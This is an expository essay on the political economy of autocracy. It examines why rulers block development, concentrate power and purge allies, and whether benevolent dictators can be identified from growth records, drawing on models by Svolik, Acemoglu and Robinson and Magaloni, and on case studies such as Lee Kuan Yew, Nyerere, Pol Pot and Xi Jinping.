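These are notorious cases, so they can't show what rulers with large holdings usually do, and slow growth in Nicaragua is not ruin. Robinson also saw no sign of dynastic ambition in Taiwan's Chiang Kai-shek, but Chiang's son became president in 1978. The cases are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that ownership makes rulers careful than against the idea that a long horizon does.

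Robinson's explanation is that a ruler with a larger stake gains more from growth but also loses more if he falls. If growth makes his fall more likely, he may prefer a poor country that he controls. Caring about the distant future can have the same effect, since it also makes a ruler care more about losing power later.

Roads are Robinson's main example. Zaire had about 90,000 miles of road at independence and about 6,000 under Mobutu, who thought roads helped people organise against him. In Haiti the network shrank from 500 miles in 1959 to 370 in 1969. Theft and neglect, rather than a plan to keep opponents apart, could explain much of this decline. The evidence of intent is clearer in Cameroon, where the first president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, always refused to pave the road between the two biggest cities, partly to limit the economic power of southern groups. Good roads would also have helped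 these rulers move troops, but Robinson replies that many dictators deliberately kept their armies weak because a strong army was also a threat.

### Blocking development

Growth can create rivals for a ruler. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) conclude that the rulers with the most to fear from it are those who are fairly secure but could still lose power. In their model, a ruler decides whether to allow a new technology or a reform that would raise output. Allowing it costs nothing and makes him richer if he stays in power. But change also creates turbulence and enriches new groups, so he loses part of his advantage as the incumbent. They call this the *political replacement effect*.

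Suppose the ruler's income from office is 100, and a reform would raise it to 110. The survival chances below fit a simple version of the model.

| Ruler's position | Chance of staying if he blocks reform | Expected income | Chance of staying if he allows it | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 40% | 40 | 50% | 55 |
| Partly secure | 80% | 80 | 60% | 66 |
| Entrenched | 100% | 100 | 100% | 110 |

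The contested ruler allows the reform because his people would quickly replace him if he blocked it. The entrenched ruler also allows it, because nothing can remove him. The partly secure ruler blocks it because he would give up a large advantage for a small gain in income.

A benevolent ruler might also block the reform, just as the altruist who expected a weak successor chose to repress the opposition. In the partly secure position, blocking the reform raises his chance of staying in power by 20 percentage points. He would therefore block it if he thought his people would benefit more than five times as much from having him rule instead of his successor as they would from the reform.

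The winners from development cannot reliably buy the old rulers' consent, because nobody could make them keep paying after the rulers had lost power. This is another commitment problem. In *Theories of "bad policy"* (1998), Robinson had already listed the inability to use such transfers among the causes of bad policy under any type of regime. The commitment problem also helps to explain why British landowners did not resist industry, even though it reduced the value of their land. They kept their political power for decades and could use it to protect themselves.

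Russia is Acemoglu and Robinson's best example. Under Nicholas I (1825–1855), the government feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities, that railways would let them move about and that education would create opposition. Russia had 501 kilometres of track in 1850, compared with 9,797 in Britain, according to Robinson's 2001 paper. Defeat in the Crimean War then showed the government that backwardness was dangerous too. Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, built railways, freed the serfs and introduced a Western legal system. In the model, an outside threat pushes rulers towards such reforms because a country that falls behind is easier to invade. The earlier fears had some basis, since industrial growth brought unrest to the cities and helped to lead to the revolution of 1905.

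The evidence for the Habsburg empire, later Austria-Hungary, is thinner. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that its government came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Yet the empire had 1,357 kilometres of track in 1850, nearly three times as much as Russia. Acemoglu and Robinson say that its rulers changed their attitude after the revolution of 1848, and they cite this, along with Russia's defeat, as a sign of what outside threats can do. But the revolution came mainly from the empire's own subjects. Spain was just as far behind in industry in 1860, so the empire's slow start doesn't prove that its government blocked development.

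A bigger difficulty is judging how secure rulers were without relying on what they did. Acemoglu and Robinson class Prussia's landowners as secure after the 1850s, when they allied with industrialists, and Russia's rulers as insecure. But Berlin had a revolution in 1848 and Russia did not, so a contemporary might well have thought Russia's rulers were more secure. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that their reading of these cases is speculative. Statements by officials and historians about Russia are good evidence that fear of losing power could delay development, but there is much less evidence that partly secure rulers are the most obstructive.

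### Where there is slack

Once a ruler has paid his supporters what they could expect from a challenger, he can spend the rest of the money as he likes. The amount left over is largest where the coalition is small. The table below uses the same budget as before and assumes that the ruler can buy part of the public good for part of the price.

| | 100 supporters, selectorate of 10,000 | 500,000 supporters, selectorate of 1,000,000 |
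|---|---|---|
| Spending needed to stay in power | About 202,000, on supporters | 1,000,000, on the public good |
| Money left over | About 798,000 | None |
| Value to each citizen under a selfish ruler | 0 | 50 |
| Value to each citizen under a benevolent ruler | About 40 | 50 |

The ruler with the large coalition has no slack because public goods reach everyone. A defector would still enjoy them after leaving the coalition, so the ruler has to match the challenger's whole offer. In this comparison, benevolence changes policy only where supporters can't already insist on good policy, but there it makes an enormous difference. Real democratic leaders have more freedom than the large-coalition ruler described here.

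In the Harvard talk, Bueno de Mesquita named rulers who had used their slack in different ways. Mobutu and Marcos stole it. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping spent it on good ideas for developing their countries. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana was just as civic-minded, in Bueno de Mesquita's view, but had bad ideas.

A cautious ruler won't spend all the leftover money. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a surplus helps a leader survive a crisis, when supporters may need extra pay to stay loyal. A benevolent ruler who thinks his country needs him has the same reason to save, and every clinic he builds reduces the reserve. How much he thinks he can safely spend will depend partly on how frightened he is of losing power.

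A ruler's slack should grow with time in office. Supporters who have survived several purges become more confident of their places, so the ruler can pay them less. In what they called quick and dirty tests, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that leaders provided fewer public goods the longer they stayed. Gilli and Li (2021) describe a similar pattern, which other researchers have named the "dictator effect", in which economic policy worsens under long-serving dictators. They explain it by what the selectorate knows about the type of dictator it has. If these findings are right, most rulers do not use their growing slack to benefit the public.

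The need to stay in power limits a ruler's other aims most when he is new and his supporters are unsure of their places, or when a crisis forces him to pay them more. At other times, his freedom to act depends largely on what he wants to do. A vaccination campaign costs money but gives rivals little help. South Korea and Taiwan could even build roads and schools under small coalitions, because their leaders thought growth would strengthen them against communist enemies. Independent courts, a free press and private fortunes outside the ruler's control are much riskier for him, however much money he has. A well-meaning ruler is therefore most likely to put off these reforms, which would protect people from a bad successor.

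## Why rulers gather control, and whether it keeps them in power

An autocrat's own officers and officials are more likely to remove him than the independent courts and free press he may fear. *Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern, 2016) uses political scientist Milan Svolik's record of how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008. About two thirds lost it by non-constitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of that group, or nearly half of all the dictators. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reports that the military took part in almost half of all leadership changes and that about a third involved open violence.

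Few dictators last as long as Museveni has. In Svolik's data, the median time in office was 3.5 years and the average was 7.2. About one dictator in ten lasted 20 years or more.

Svolik distinguishes two dangers that rulers face. Ordinary people may rebel, which he calls the problem of authoritarian control, and allies may turn on the ruler, which he calls the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. Measures against popular revolt can make allies more dangerous. A ruler who relies on soldiers to put down protests gives the army the means to make demands of him or overthrow him.

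### How small steps add up

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models the struggle between a ruler and his allies. The ruler's position gives him chances to take more than his agreed share of power. He might replace a general with a cousin, or move a police unit into his own office. No court will stop him, so his allies can only threaten a coup. Because they see his actions imperfectly, they often can't tell a power grab from an ordinary reshuffle.

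Suppose an ally's position is worth 100 to him while the ruler shares power, and 40 if the ruler takes that power away. A coup has an 80% chance of success. If it succeeds, the ally keeps his 100, and if it fails, he loses everything, so a coup is worth 80 to him. Doing nothing is worth 100 − 60*p*, where *p* is the chance that the ruler is grabbing power. The ally should join a coup when *p* is above one third.

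The allies start by thinking there is a 30% chance that the ruler is grabbing power. An alarming sign, such as a sudden dismissal, appears 60% of the time when he is and 20% of the time when he isn't. After such a sign, the allies should put the chance of a grab at about 56%, so they strike. Without one, they should put it at about 18%, so they wait. A ruler who grabs power therefore has a 40% chance of facing no reaction.

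Each time a ruler succeeds in taking more power, the next coup becomes harder, because the ruler now controls another regiment or ministry. If a coup's chance of success falls to 60%, the allies need to be two-thirds sure before they act, so the same alarming sign is no longer enough. If it falls below 40%, they are better off submitting even when they are certain. Svolik calls a regime a *contested dictatorship* while the allies can still threaten the ruler, and an *established dictatorship* once they can't.

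Allies need a share of power as well as money. As McGovern explains, if a ruler underpays an ally, the ally loses that year's income but can still threaten him the next year. If the ally loses his regiment, he can no longer threaten the ruler, who may soon stop paying him too.

Honest rulers also have reason to fear their allies. In the example, about 44% of the alarming signs come from rulers who have taken nothing, and the allies strike anyway. A benevolent ruler who can't prove he intends to share power may decide he will be safe only when his allies are too weak to hurt him, and then he will start doing what they suspected him of.

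Gathering control is a gamble. Suppose a ruler who shares power has a 15% risk of removal each year, and that gathering control raises the risk to 30% a year for three years, after which it drops to 3%. Only about a third of the rulers who gather control will survive the three dangerous years. About half will fall within two years, whereas half of those who share power will last more than four. Yet those who gather control will average about 14 years in office, compared with about seven for those who share it, because the survivors stay for decades. A list of famous long-serving dictators would therefore consist mostly of rulers who gathered control, even if most who tried it fell early.

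McGovern argues that purging close allies is the best long-term strategy for a dictator who survives the initial danger. He loses some powerful supporters, but he also breaks the networks of trust that plotters need, and their replacements have less power of their own. Her main example is Stalin, who first removed Leon Trotsky's left wing of the Communist Party, then Nikolai Bukharin's right wing, and eventually many of the old revolutionaries, and who ruled until his death in 1953. One case can't show how often purges work, and a ruler who lasts for decades has more time to purge people.

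Gathering some power but not enough can be worse than gathering none. Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate this with a model by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors. Four politicians have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10. Any group can eliminate the others if it has more power than they do, but its members can't credibly promise not to turn on each other later. The three weaker politicians have 12 between them, so they can eliminate the one with 10. They are then safe from one another. Any two of them could eliminate the third, but the weaker of the two would refuse because the stronger could then eliminate him.

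If a fifth politician with a power of 20 joins them, all five are safe. The other four together could remove the newcomer, but the one with a power of 10 won't help, because the remaining three would then eliminate him. This example roughly fits the Soviet leadership around Stalin's death. Lavrentiy Beria, the feared security chief, kept his place while Stalin lived, although Stalin may have been preparing to remove him. Beria's colleagues arrested him within four months of Stalin's death and executed him that December.

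### When rulers make their move

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, use an index of personalism that runs from 0 to 1 and covers dictatorships from 1946 to 2010. It combines eight signs, four of which concern the security forces:

- the ruler personally controls the security services;
- he promotes officers for their loyalty, or forces out those from other groups;
- he creates armed units loyal to himself;
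- he imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

The other four concern civilian politics:

- he makes high office depend on personal loyalty;
- he creates a new ruling party after taking power;
- he chooses the party's executive committee;
- that committee merely approves his decisions, or doesn't exist.

On average, scores rise quickly early in a ruler's tenure and level off after about 20 years. Average scores across all dictatorships also rose fairly steadily between 1950 and 2010. New rulers usually pay more attention to the security forces than to the party.

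Some of these steps are hard to hide. The army will notice a new presidential guard, so secrecy can't fully explain why allies allow them. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda review several advantages that can protect a ruler from his allies' reaction. The allies may belong to rival factions that can't work together. Oil money may let him pay for support without sharing power, or a foreign government may be ready to defend him. In a large ruling group, each member may also hope someone else will take the risk of stopping him.

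Surviving a coup attempt also strengthens a ruler, because he learns who his enemies are and has an excuse to remove them, and the allies who stayed out of the plot have just seen one fail. On the same index, the average dictator's score rose by about 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt, but by 0.06 in a year when he survived one. Within two years of a failed coup, the predicted score rose from about 0.37 to about 0.50.

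Muammar Gaddafi, who ruled Libya from 1969 to 2011, followed this pattern. He took power with a group of young officers and governed through a council of twelve. By 1974 he had given up the premiership and his other administrative duties, and his influence seemed to be fading. In 1975 some members of the council attempted a coup and failed. Gaddafi cut the council to five members and abolished it two years later. Members of his tribe, and later his own family, moved into sensitive posts in the army and security services.

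Average scores had drifted slightly downwards in the years before a failed coup, which makes it less likely that rulers who were already grabbing power provoked the coups. The rise afterwards was clearest in control of the security forces, where a frightened ruler would presumably start. The evidence for a sharp rise in the first few years is stronger than the evidence for a lasting effect.

### Promises that allies can believe

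A ruler could also try to win his allies' trust. In *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Magaloni (2008) argues that paying them isn't enough. If loyal allies build no forces of their own, the ruler can stop rewarding them whenever he likes. Allies strong enough to overthrow him may take his money and rebel anyway. Every ally therefore has a reason to become strong, which puts the ruler in constant danger.

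Magaloni's solution is a ruling party that controls appointments. Suppose a plot would give an official a 20% chance of seizing power worth 1,000 to him. That chance is worth 200, or 100 after subtracting the 100 needed to organise the plot. If the party offers him a 60% chance of a career worth 200, loyalty is worth 120, so he stays loyal. But if the ruler can cancel appointments on a whim, and the official expects him to do so half the time, loyalty is worth only 60, so the official plots.

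For this to work, the ruler has to give up absolute power over appointments, and officials have to expect the party to last long enough to reward them. Magaloni found that among autocracies between 1950 and 2000, party regimes were more stable than military ones. Single-party regimes also lasted longer than those whose ruling party had to compete in multiparty elections, even though she thinks such elections strengthen the party against the dictator.

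Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, focus more on what allies know. If a ruler says a crisis has left less money to share, his allies can't easily tell whether he is keeping the money for himself. Regular meetings of a ruling council or legislature give them a chance to check, and they will also notice if he breaks that body's rules.

In the earlier coup example, suppose that with regular meetings, an alarming sign appears 90% of the time when the ruler is grabbing power and only 2% of the time when he isn't. Allies who see the sign can then be about 95% sure he is grabbing power, instead of 56%.

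| Chance that a coup succeeds | How sure allies must be before they act | Response without meetings (56% sure) | Response with meetings (95% sure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | Coup | Coup |
| 60% | 67% | No coup | Coup |
| 30% | They never act | No coup | No coup |

Meetings also help an honest ruler by cutting his risk of accidentally setting off a coup from 20% to 2%. But better information doesn't help allies whose coup would probably fail. Boix and Svolik therefore expect rulers to abandon these institutions once power has shifted far enough in their favour, and find support for this in the history of the Soviet Politburo. They also find that dictators with such institutions last longer and are less vulnerable to economic downturns. This may be partly because rulers who already feel safe are more willing to allow a legislature.

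Sharing power can also arm a ruler's rivals. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine, 2024) gives the example of Chad, where a 1979 peace deal divided the presidency, vice-presidency and defence ministry among three warring groups. The defence minister used his troops to attack the government and had won by 1982. Across Africa, members of ethnic groups with posts in the central government attempt coups more often, and succeed more often, than members of excluded groups. Many African leaders keep the defence ministry for themselves or give it only to members of their own party.

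Suppose a ruler and his rivals are dividing revenue worth 100, and a war between them would destroy 20 of it. The rivals have a 30% chance of winning a war now, so fighting is worth 24 to them and 56 to him. If he gives them ministries and regiments, their chance of winning rises to 60%. They can then demand 48, which leaves him 52, so he would rather fight now. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the rivals 35, but there is a commitment problem on the rivals' side instead of his, because they can't promise to stay satisfied with 35 once they have the regiments.

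In Paine's model, a ruler values office for what it brings him, so he may risk losing power in a revolt if keeping the peace would mean giving up too much. Paine points out that scholars often assume instead that leaders put political survival above everything else. A benevolent ruler might give up more for peace because a war would hurt his people, but he might also fight if he thought his rivals would govern very badly.

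### Fear, loyalty and bad decisions

People who fear a ruler will praise him whatever their real opinion, so the more he frightens them, the less he knows about how much support he has. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the *dictator's dilemma*. A kind ruler can have a similar problem. To find out whether his new clinics are working, he depends on reports from officials, who may exaggerate if he can end their careers and no newspaper can check the figures.

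A ruler may deliberately choose less competent advisers. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a ruler who doesn't know when he is in danger and needs an adviser to warn him. A highly competent adviser can tell when the ruler is about to fall, but may keep quiet in the hope of a job with the opposition. A less competent adviser doesn't risk betraying the ruler because he is never sure enough that the ruler will fall.

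Suppose a ruler is in danger 30% of the time and can always save himself with a cautious policy that lowers his payoff by 10. A brilliant adviser always recognises the danger but hides it a quarter of the time. A mediocre adviser never lies but is right only 80% of the time, so he misses some dangers and raises some false alarms.

| | Brilliant adviser | Mediocre adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ruler loses power | 7.5% | 6% |
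| Chance that he pays for the cautious policy | 22.5% | 38% |
| Expected cost if losing power costs 50 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Expected cost if losing power costs 200 | 17.3 | 15.8 |

If the ruler could retire peacefully, losing power might lower his payoff by 50, and he would choose the brilliant adviser. If his successors would imprison or kill him, it might lower his payoff by 200, and he would choose the mediocre one. Repression makes the larger loss more likely. In the model, a repressive ruler who lost power would be especially dangerous if he returned, so his successors have more reason to execute him. He therefore surrounds himself with loyal but less capable people, who give him bad advice even on matters where nobody would have had a reason to betray him.

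Egorov and Sonin apply this to Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Over more than two decades in power, Putin came to rely more on old personal connections than on professional officials, and gave senior government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Before the invasion, he ignored advice from military and foreign-policy experts unless it fully supported his decision. Their other examples include Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and Mao's Great Leap Forward.

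These examples are weak evidence on their own, because all of them ended badly. Putin's seizure of Crimea in 2014 also looked reckless, but it did him much less harm. A government can also make such mistakes when no one man holds all the power. A military junta led Argentina into the Falklands War in 1982, and Egorov and Sonin mention the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, whose planners badly underestimated the later costs. They also cite broader research that found autocrats' policies get worse towards the end of their time in office, and studies in several settings that confirmed the trade-off between loyalty and competence. One exception is Francisco Franco of Spain, who brought in capable economic reformers in the late 1950s, after nearly two decades in power. Repression had fallen sharply by then, so even this case is consistent with the model.

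Repression also increases as dictators gather personal power, according to *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020). One likely reason is that a ruler who has sidelined his party and generals has removed the people who could have refused to support repression. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda report that other researchers have linked personalist rule to more wars, poorer economic performance and a greater risk that the state will fail when the regime collapses.

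Repression doesn't make a ruler completely safe. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model in which repression makes protests rarer but more dangerous to the ruler. If people march despite the risk of prison, onlookers learn how strongly the marchers oppose the regime, and more onlookers may join in.

### Xi Jinping's China

Mao's successors had seen what one man's unchecked power could do. After his death in 1976, they developed a power-sharing arrangement that lasted more than three decades, according to PRI (2022). It relied on an old guard who had the experience and personal networks to restrain a leader. They could do this only if they trusted one another enough to act together.

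Xi Jinping became party leader in November 2012 and began a large anti-corruption campaign. It soon brought down Zhou Yongkang, the former head of domestic security, and two retired vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022, with a Politburo Standing Committee made up largely of his allies.

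These steps were easy to see, but their purpose was less obvious, at least in the early years. Corruption in the party and army was a real problem, and an honest reformer would have arrested powerful people too. Like the allies in Svolik's model, Xi's colleagues had to work out whether he was fighting corruption or gathering power for himself. By 2018 the answer was clearer, but many of the people who might have organised resistance had retired or were in prison.

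The purges later reached men Xi himself had promoted. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, whom many observers had considered a close ally of Xi. By then, only one of the six generals who had joined Xi on the commission in 2022 remained in place.

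Xi removed so many commanders without a coup that he seems to have had little to fear from them, as in an established dictatorship. But he may have removed them because he felt insecure. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, and the generals may also have been corrupt. Whatever the reason, their replacements have good reason to avoid giving Xi bad news. That could matter a great deal if he asks them whether an invasion of Taiwan would succeed.

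### The ruler or the regime

Gathering control can help a ruler while harming his regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, found that concentrating power in one leader makes military-led regimes more durable but party-led regimes, such as China's, less so.

The arguments about trust suggest why. Military-led regimes are usually short-lived, and several of their officers may command enough troops to attempt a coup. A ruler who brings those troops under his control removes a serious threat to the regime as well as to himself. A ruling party already gives its members a reason to be loyal, because they expect it to reward them in future. If the ruler takes over all appointments, they have less reason to be loyal.

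Geddes and colleagues also found that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis if he had concentrated great power in his own hands. *When Dictators Die* found that most regimes survive such a death. The two findings are compatible because many dictators hold less personal power. Ahmed Sékou Touré of Guinea had a ruling party, a legislature and regular elections, but when he died in 1984 the army seized power before anyone had settled the succession. The new rulers disbanded the party and abolished the constitution. In Tanzania, by contrast, Julius Nyerere handed over the presidency in 1985 and his party stayed in power.

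How a regime ends also depends on how its leaders have shared power. Leaders who decide things together tend to negotiate their way out, and democracy usually follows when they do. Rulers of personalised dictatorships often fight to the end, and democracy is then less likely. A ruler who gathers control to protect his people may therefore leave them with a more violent change of government and a worse successor.

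The argument's third premise is that rulers usually keep power by concentrating control. This is true if it means that autocrats confine important decisions to a few people, but much weaker if it means that one person decides everything, since Boix and Svolik describe single-ruler dictatorships as a minority. Taking personal control can greatly lengthen a ruler's career if he survives the attempt, but a party that hopes to govern for generations has good reason to stop him.

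A benevolent ruler who cares more about his programme than about his career should want to share power with such a party. He would have to leave its leaders strong enough to overthrow him and accept that they might do so by mistake or for selfish reasons.

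## What benevolence in a ruler is, and how often it shows

A benevolent ruler and a shrewd selfish one will often do the same things. Both will build a port that brings in more tax than it costs. Clinics for retired farmers may be worth just as much to the public, but they bring in almost no tax. A ruler who cares about the people he governs builds them anyway, while a selfish ruler builds them only if he needs the farmers' support. So the clinics, unlike the port, are evidence about a ruler's motives.

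Sincere ideology can look like benevolence, because believers also make sacrifices for people who can't repay them. The difference appears when a policy hurts the people it was supposed to help. Suppose a ruler merges small farms into collectives and harvests fall by a third. The smaller harvest gives him a reason to stop if he did it for the farmers' sake, but not if he did it because he thinks private farming is wrong. Believers may also care about only some of the people they govern. A ruler who builds schools for his own ethnic group and drives another group off its land is benevolent towards part of the population at most.

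Competence is separate from motive. A competent ruler might have foreseen that the collectives would fail, or tried them in one district first. A kind but incompetent ruler does harm until he learns of it, which may take years if his officials are afraid to tell him.

### Three sincere dictators

Thorsen studied three famous dictators separately from her random sample of 20: Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, Julius Nyerere of Tanzania and Pol Pot of Cambodia. She chose them because each had great freedom to act and already had a reputation for wanting more than power and money, so they can't show how common such rulers are. Her tests raised her confidence that each man was strongly ideological from 30% to more than 95%.

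Lee was prime minister from 1959 to 1990. He made education free, and the number of teachers doubled in the 1960s. His government brought corruption charges against senior members of his own party, including the minister for national development in 1986. From the 1970s he replaced the party's founding generation with younger people. Many of the founders didn't want to go, and the party lost votes during the change, but by 1988 Lee was the only one left. He lived frugally and stepped down while he was still popular.

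Most of this also has a selfish explanation. Singapore had no natural resources and needed skilled workers, so its schools were more an economic investment, like the port, than a welfare service, like the clinics. Removing powerful colleagues can make a ruler safer. Lee chose his successor and stayed on as an adviser, and his son became prime minister in 2004. But a purely selfish man with so much control would probably have stolen more. Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and Suharto in Indonesia announced similar development plans but were highly corrupt. Thorsen reports that even Lee's enemies thought he was a patriot and not out for himself.

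Lee had firm ideas about what was good for people and gave them little say. He jailed left-wing opponents without trial. He believed that some people had better genes than others, and offered educated women tax deductions for having children, an unpopular policy.

Nyerere led Tanzania from independence in 1961 until 1985. He wanted a self-reliant socialist country based on *ujamaa*, a Swahili word for "familyhood". In 1967 he introduced a code that barred leaders from drawing more than one salary, which upset many people in his government. During an economic crisis he cut his pay to £3,000 a year, which Thorsen describes as the lowest of any national leader at the time. He also nationalised companies, held back industry so that farming could keep up, and collectivised the farms by force. These policies ruined the economy. Nyerere admitted they had failed and handed power to Ali Hassan Mwinyi,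 a known supporter of reform. Experts on the country told Thorsen Nyerere could have stayed in power for many more years.

His record was better in other areas. On a corruption scale from 0 to 4, where higher scores mean less corruption, Tanzania scored 1.5 before he took over and between 3.5 and 4 while he governed. Thorsen also credits him with the country's unusually low level of ethnic tension, which continues today.

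One part of Thorsen's case for Nyerere's sincerity is weak. She argues that a man who only wanted power wouldn't have relied on poor farmers, because they were scattered across a huge country with little transport and were hard to organise. She also argues that collectivisation put his power at risk because it angered them. But if the farmers were too weak to be useful allies, their anger probably wasn't much of a threat to him. The evidence from his pay, the salary rules and his resignation doesn't have this problem.

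Pol Pot ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. His communist movement, the Khmer Rouge, forced city dwellers into labour camps and killed about 40% of them. He also hunted down Cambodia's ethnic Vietnamese, although Vietnam was certain to win a war. Vietnam invaded and drove him out. He could have retired abroad on stolen money, but he went on leading the Khmer Rouge from the Thai border for more than a decade. In 1990 defectors described him teaching students how to make a revolution. Some people who had known him before he took power denied that he was selfish, even though his regime had killed their relatives.

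Thorsen concludes that paranoia can't explain the killings under Pol Pot without his ideology. Pol Pot was sincere but not benevolent, even towards his own side. He said he was acting for the rural Khmers, the country's ethnic majority, but his regime killed them too when they stepped out of line.

| | Lee | Nyerere | Pol Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose welfare counted | Everyone's, though he thought some people had better genes | Nearly everyone's, except those he called exploiters | Obedient rural Khmers' |
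| What he gave up | Chances to get rich, and later his office | Part of his salary, and later his office | A comfortable exile |
| What he did when his policies hurt people | Seldom faced this test, because living standards rose | Admitted failure and made way for a reformer | Killed people who complained |
| Economic result | Rapid growth | Ruin | Ruin |

Nyerere is arguably a clearer case of benevolence than Lee, although ranking them by economic growth would put Lee first. Nyerere gave up a programme he had believed in all his adult life because it was hurting people, whereas Lee was successful enough that he rarely had to choose between his plans and the public.

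But Nyerere took a long time to change his mind. His popularity had been falling since the mid-1970s, and foreign donors kept his government going until the early 1980s. He had made Tanzania a one-party state early on, so his policies went through in their original radical form with little discussion.

### What a growth record can show

Admirers of autocrats like Lee usually point to economic growth, but a selfish ruler may want growth too. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, accept that growth figures can't separate benevolent autocrats from those who promote growth for their own advantage. They therefore treat the share of autocrats with good growth records as an upper limit on the share who are benevolent. That limit would hold if benevolent rulers always succeeded, but Nyerere failed, so the real share could be higher.

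Growth is also a poor guide to what a ruler has achieved, whatever his motives. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, compare the problem to judging teachers by their pupils' test scores. A country's growth depends partly on its leader, partly on lasting conditions such as geography and institutions, and partly on luck. In their simulations, the leader's effect on annual growth has a standard deviation (typical size) of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point for lasting conditions and 5 points for luck in any single year.

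Suppose a country grows 3 percentage points a year faster than its neighbours while a certain leader is in office. A simplified calculation from these figures gives the following estimates of his contribution.

| Years in office | Best estimate of his contribution | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 points a year | −1.7 to 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.2 points a year | −1.2 to 3.5 |
| 20 | 1.5 points a year | −0.6 to 3.6 |

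Good and bad luck tend to cancel out over a long period, but a country's lasting advantages keep helping it grow. Even a country with 20 years of excellent growth might have grown just as fast under someone else, so its leader may have contributed nothing.

Easterly and Pennings improved on this by also using each country's growth under its other leaders. Of about 650 leaders who had served at least three years, they still found only about 45 whose effect on growth they could distinguish from zero. Assuming all leaders were equally good gave more accurate results than judging each leader by their average growth rate. Autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to be among the 45. Seretse Khama, the first president of democratic Botswana, had the largest positive effect. General Raoul Cédras of Haiti, whose overthrow of an elected president led to crippling foreign sanctions, had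 the largest negative effect.

In his earlier paper on benevolent autocrats, Easterly asked why growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies. A popular explanation is that autocracies have very good and very bad rulers, while democratic leaders make little difference. If so, growth should differ a lot from one autocrat to the next. Easterly found that it varied much more within each leader's time in office than between leaders, especially in autocracies. Fast growth under an autocrat also tended to fade. He thought a better explanation was that democracies cope better with shocks, such as a fall in commodity prices. But autocracies are also more likely to be poor, at war or dependent on commodity exports, and these conditions could explain their wider variation in growth just as well.

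Easterly suggests that people believe in benevolent autocrats partly because they confuse the chance that a country with an economic boom is an autocracy with the chance that an autocracy has a boom. Suppose there are 60 autocracies and 40 democracies, and that 10% of the autocracies and 5% of the democracies have a boom. Only six of the 60 autocracies then have one, but they account for six of the eight booms, which makes autocracy look like a reliable way to get growth.

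### When autocrats die

Leaders often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after a change of leader can mislead. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2004, an early version of an article published in 2005), Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy. They left out assassinations because the timing of those might depend on it.

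Economic growth changed after the deaths of autocrats, but there was no detectable change after the deaths of democratic leaders. Growth tended to improve when an autocrat died, by as much as 3 percentage points a year for the most autocratic. Leaders who died in office were on average eight years older than leaders in general, so part of the improvement could come from replacing an old ruler with a younger one.

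This finding is compatible with that of Easterly and Pennings. The 57 deaths together can show that autocrats affect growth, even if any one autocrat's record is weak evidence of how much he affected it.

One of the sharpest changes came in Mozambique. Samora Machel, a former guerrilla leader, became president in 1975. He nationalised all the land and declared education and health care free for everyone. Most Portuguese settlers fled, a new guerrilla war began, and growth averaged −7.7% a year until he died in 1986. His foreign minister, Joaquim Chissano, took over, moved towards free markets and sought peace with the rebels. From then until Jones and Olken wrote, growth averaged 2.4% a year.

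Machel promised free schools and clinics, as a benevolent ruler might, so he may have meant well. Chissano, his successor, had different policies and perhaps better judgement, and the war eventually ended. After a ruler's sudden death, the new ruler may differ in intentions, policies and judgement all at once, so comparing the country before and after can show that rulers matter but not whether their intentions do.

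### Counting good and bad autocrats

Rizio and Skali compared growth under each of 661 autocrats with the average for all countries and years. Their data cover 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. Even if no autocrat had any effect on growth, luck would make about 2.5% of them look significantly good and another 2.5% significantly bad.

| | Expected by luck alone | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly good for growth | 2.5% (about 17 autocrats) | 3.3% (about 22) |
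| Significantly bad for growth | 2.5% (about 17 autocrats) | 6.8% (about 45) |

The number of good records is close enough to 17 for luck to explain it, but the number of bad ones is much too high. Among the 189 autocrats who ruled for more than ten years, 2.1% had significantly good records and 5.8% had significantly bad ones, though the excess of bad records in this smaller group is only borderline significant.

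Rizio and Skali also looked at whether growth changed when these rulers took power. It fell after the bad ones took over, so they weren't simply unlucky in their timing. Growth didn't change significantly after the good ones took over, and Rizio and Skali concluded that these rulers mostly benefited from growth that was already under way. But some of their estimates suggest that growth rose by about 3 points a year under a good autocrat, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether these rulers deserve credit.

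The main test can also miss successful rulers. An autocrat who raised growth by 1 percentage point a year for a decade would have done his country a great service, but the test would rarely distinguish his effect from luck. The finding that significantly good autocrats are no more common than chance would produce rules out large numbers of spectacular successes, but many autocrats could still have been modestly successful.

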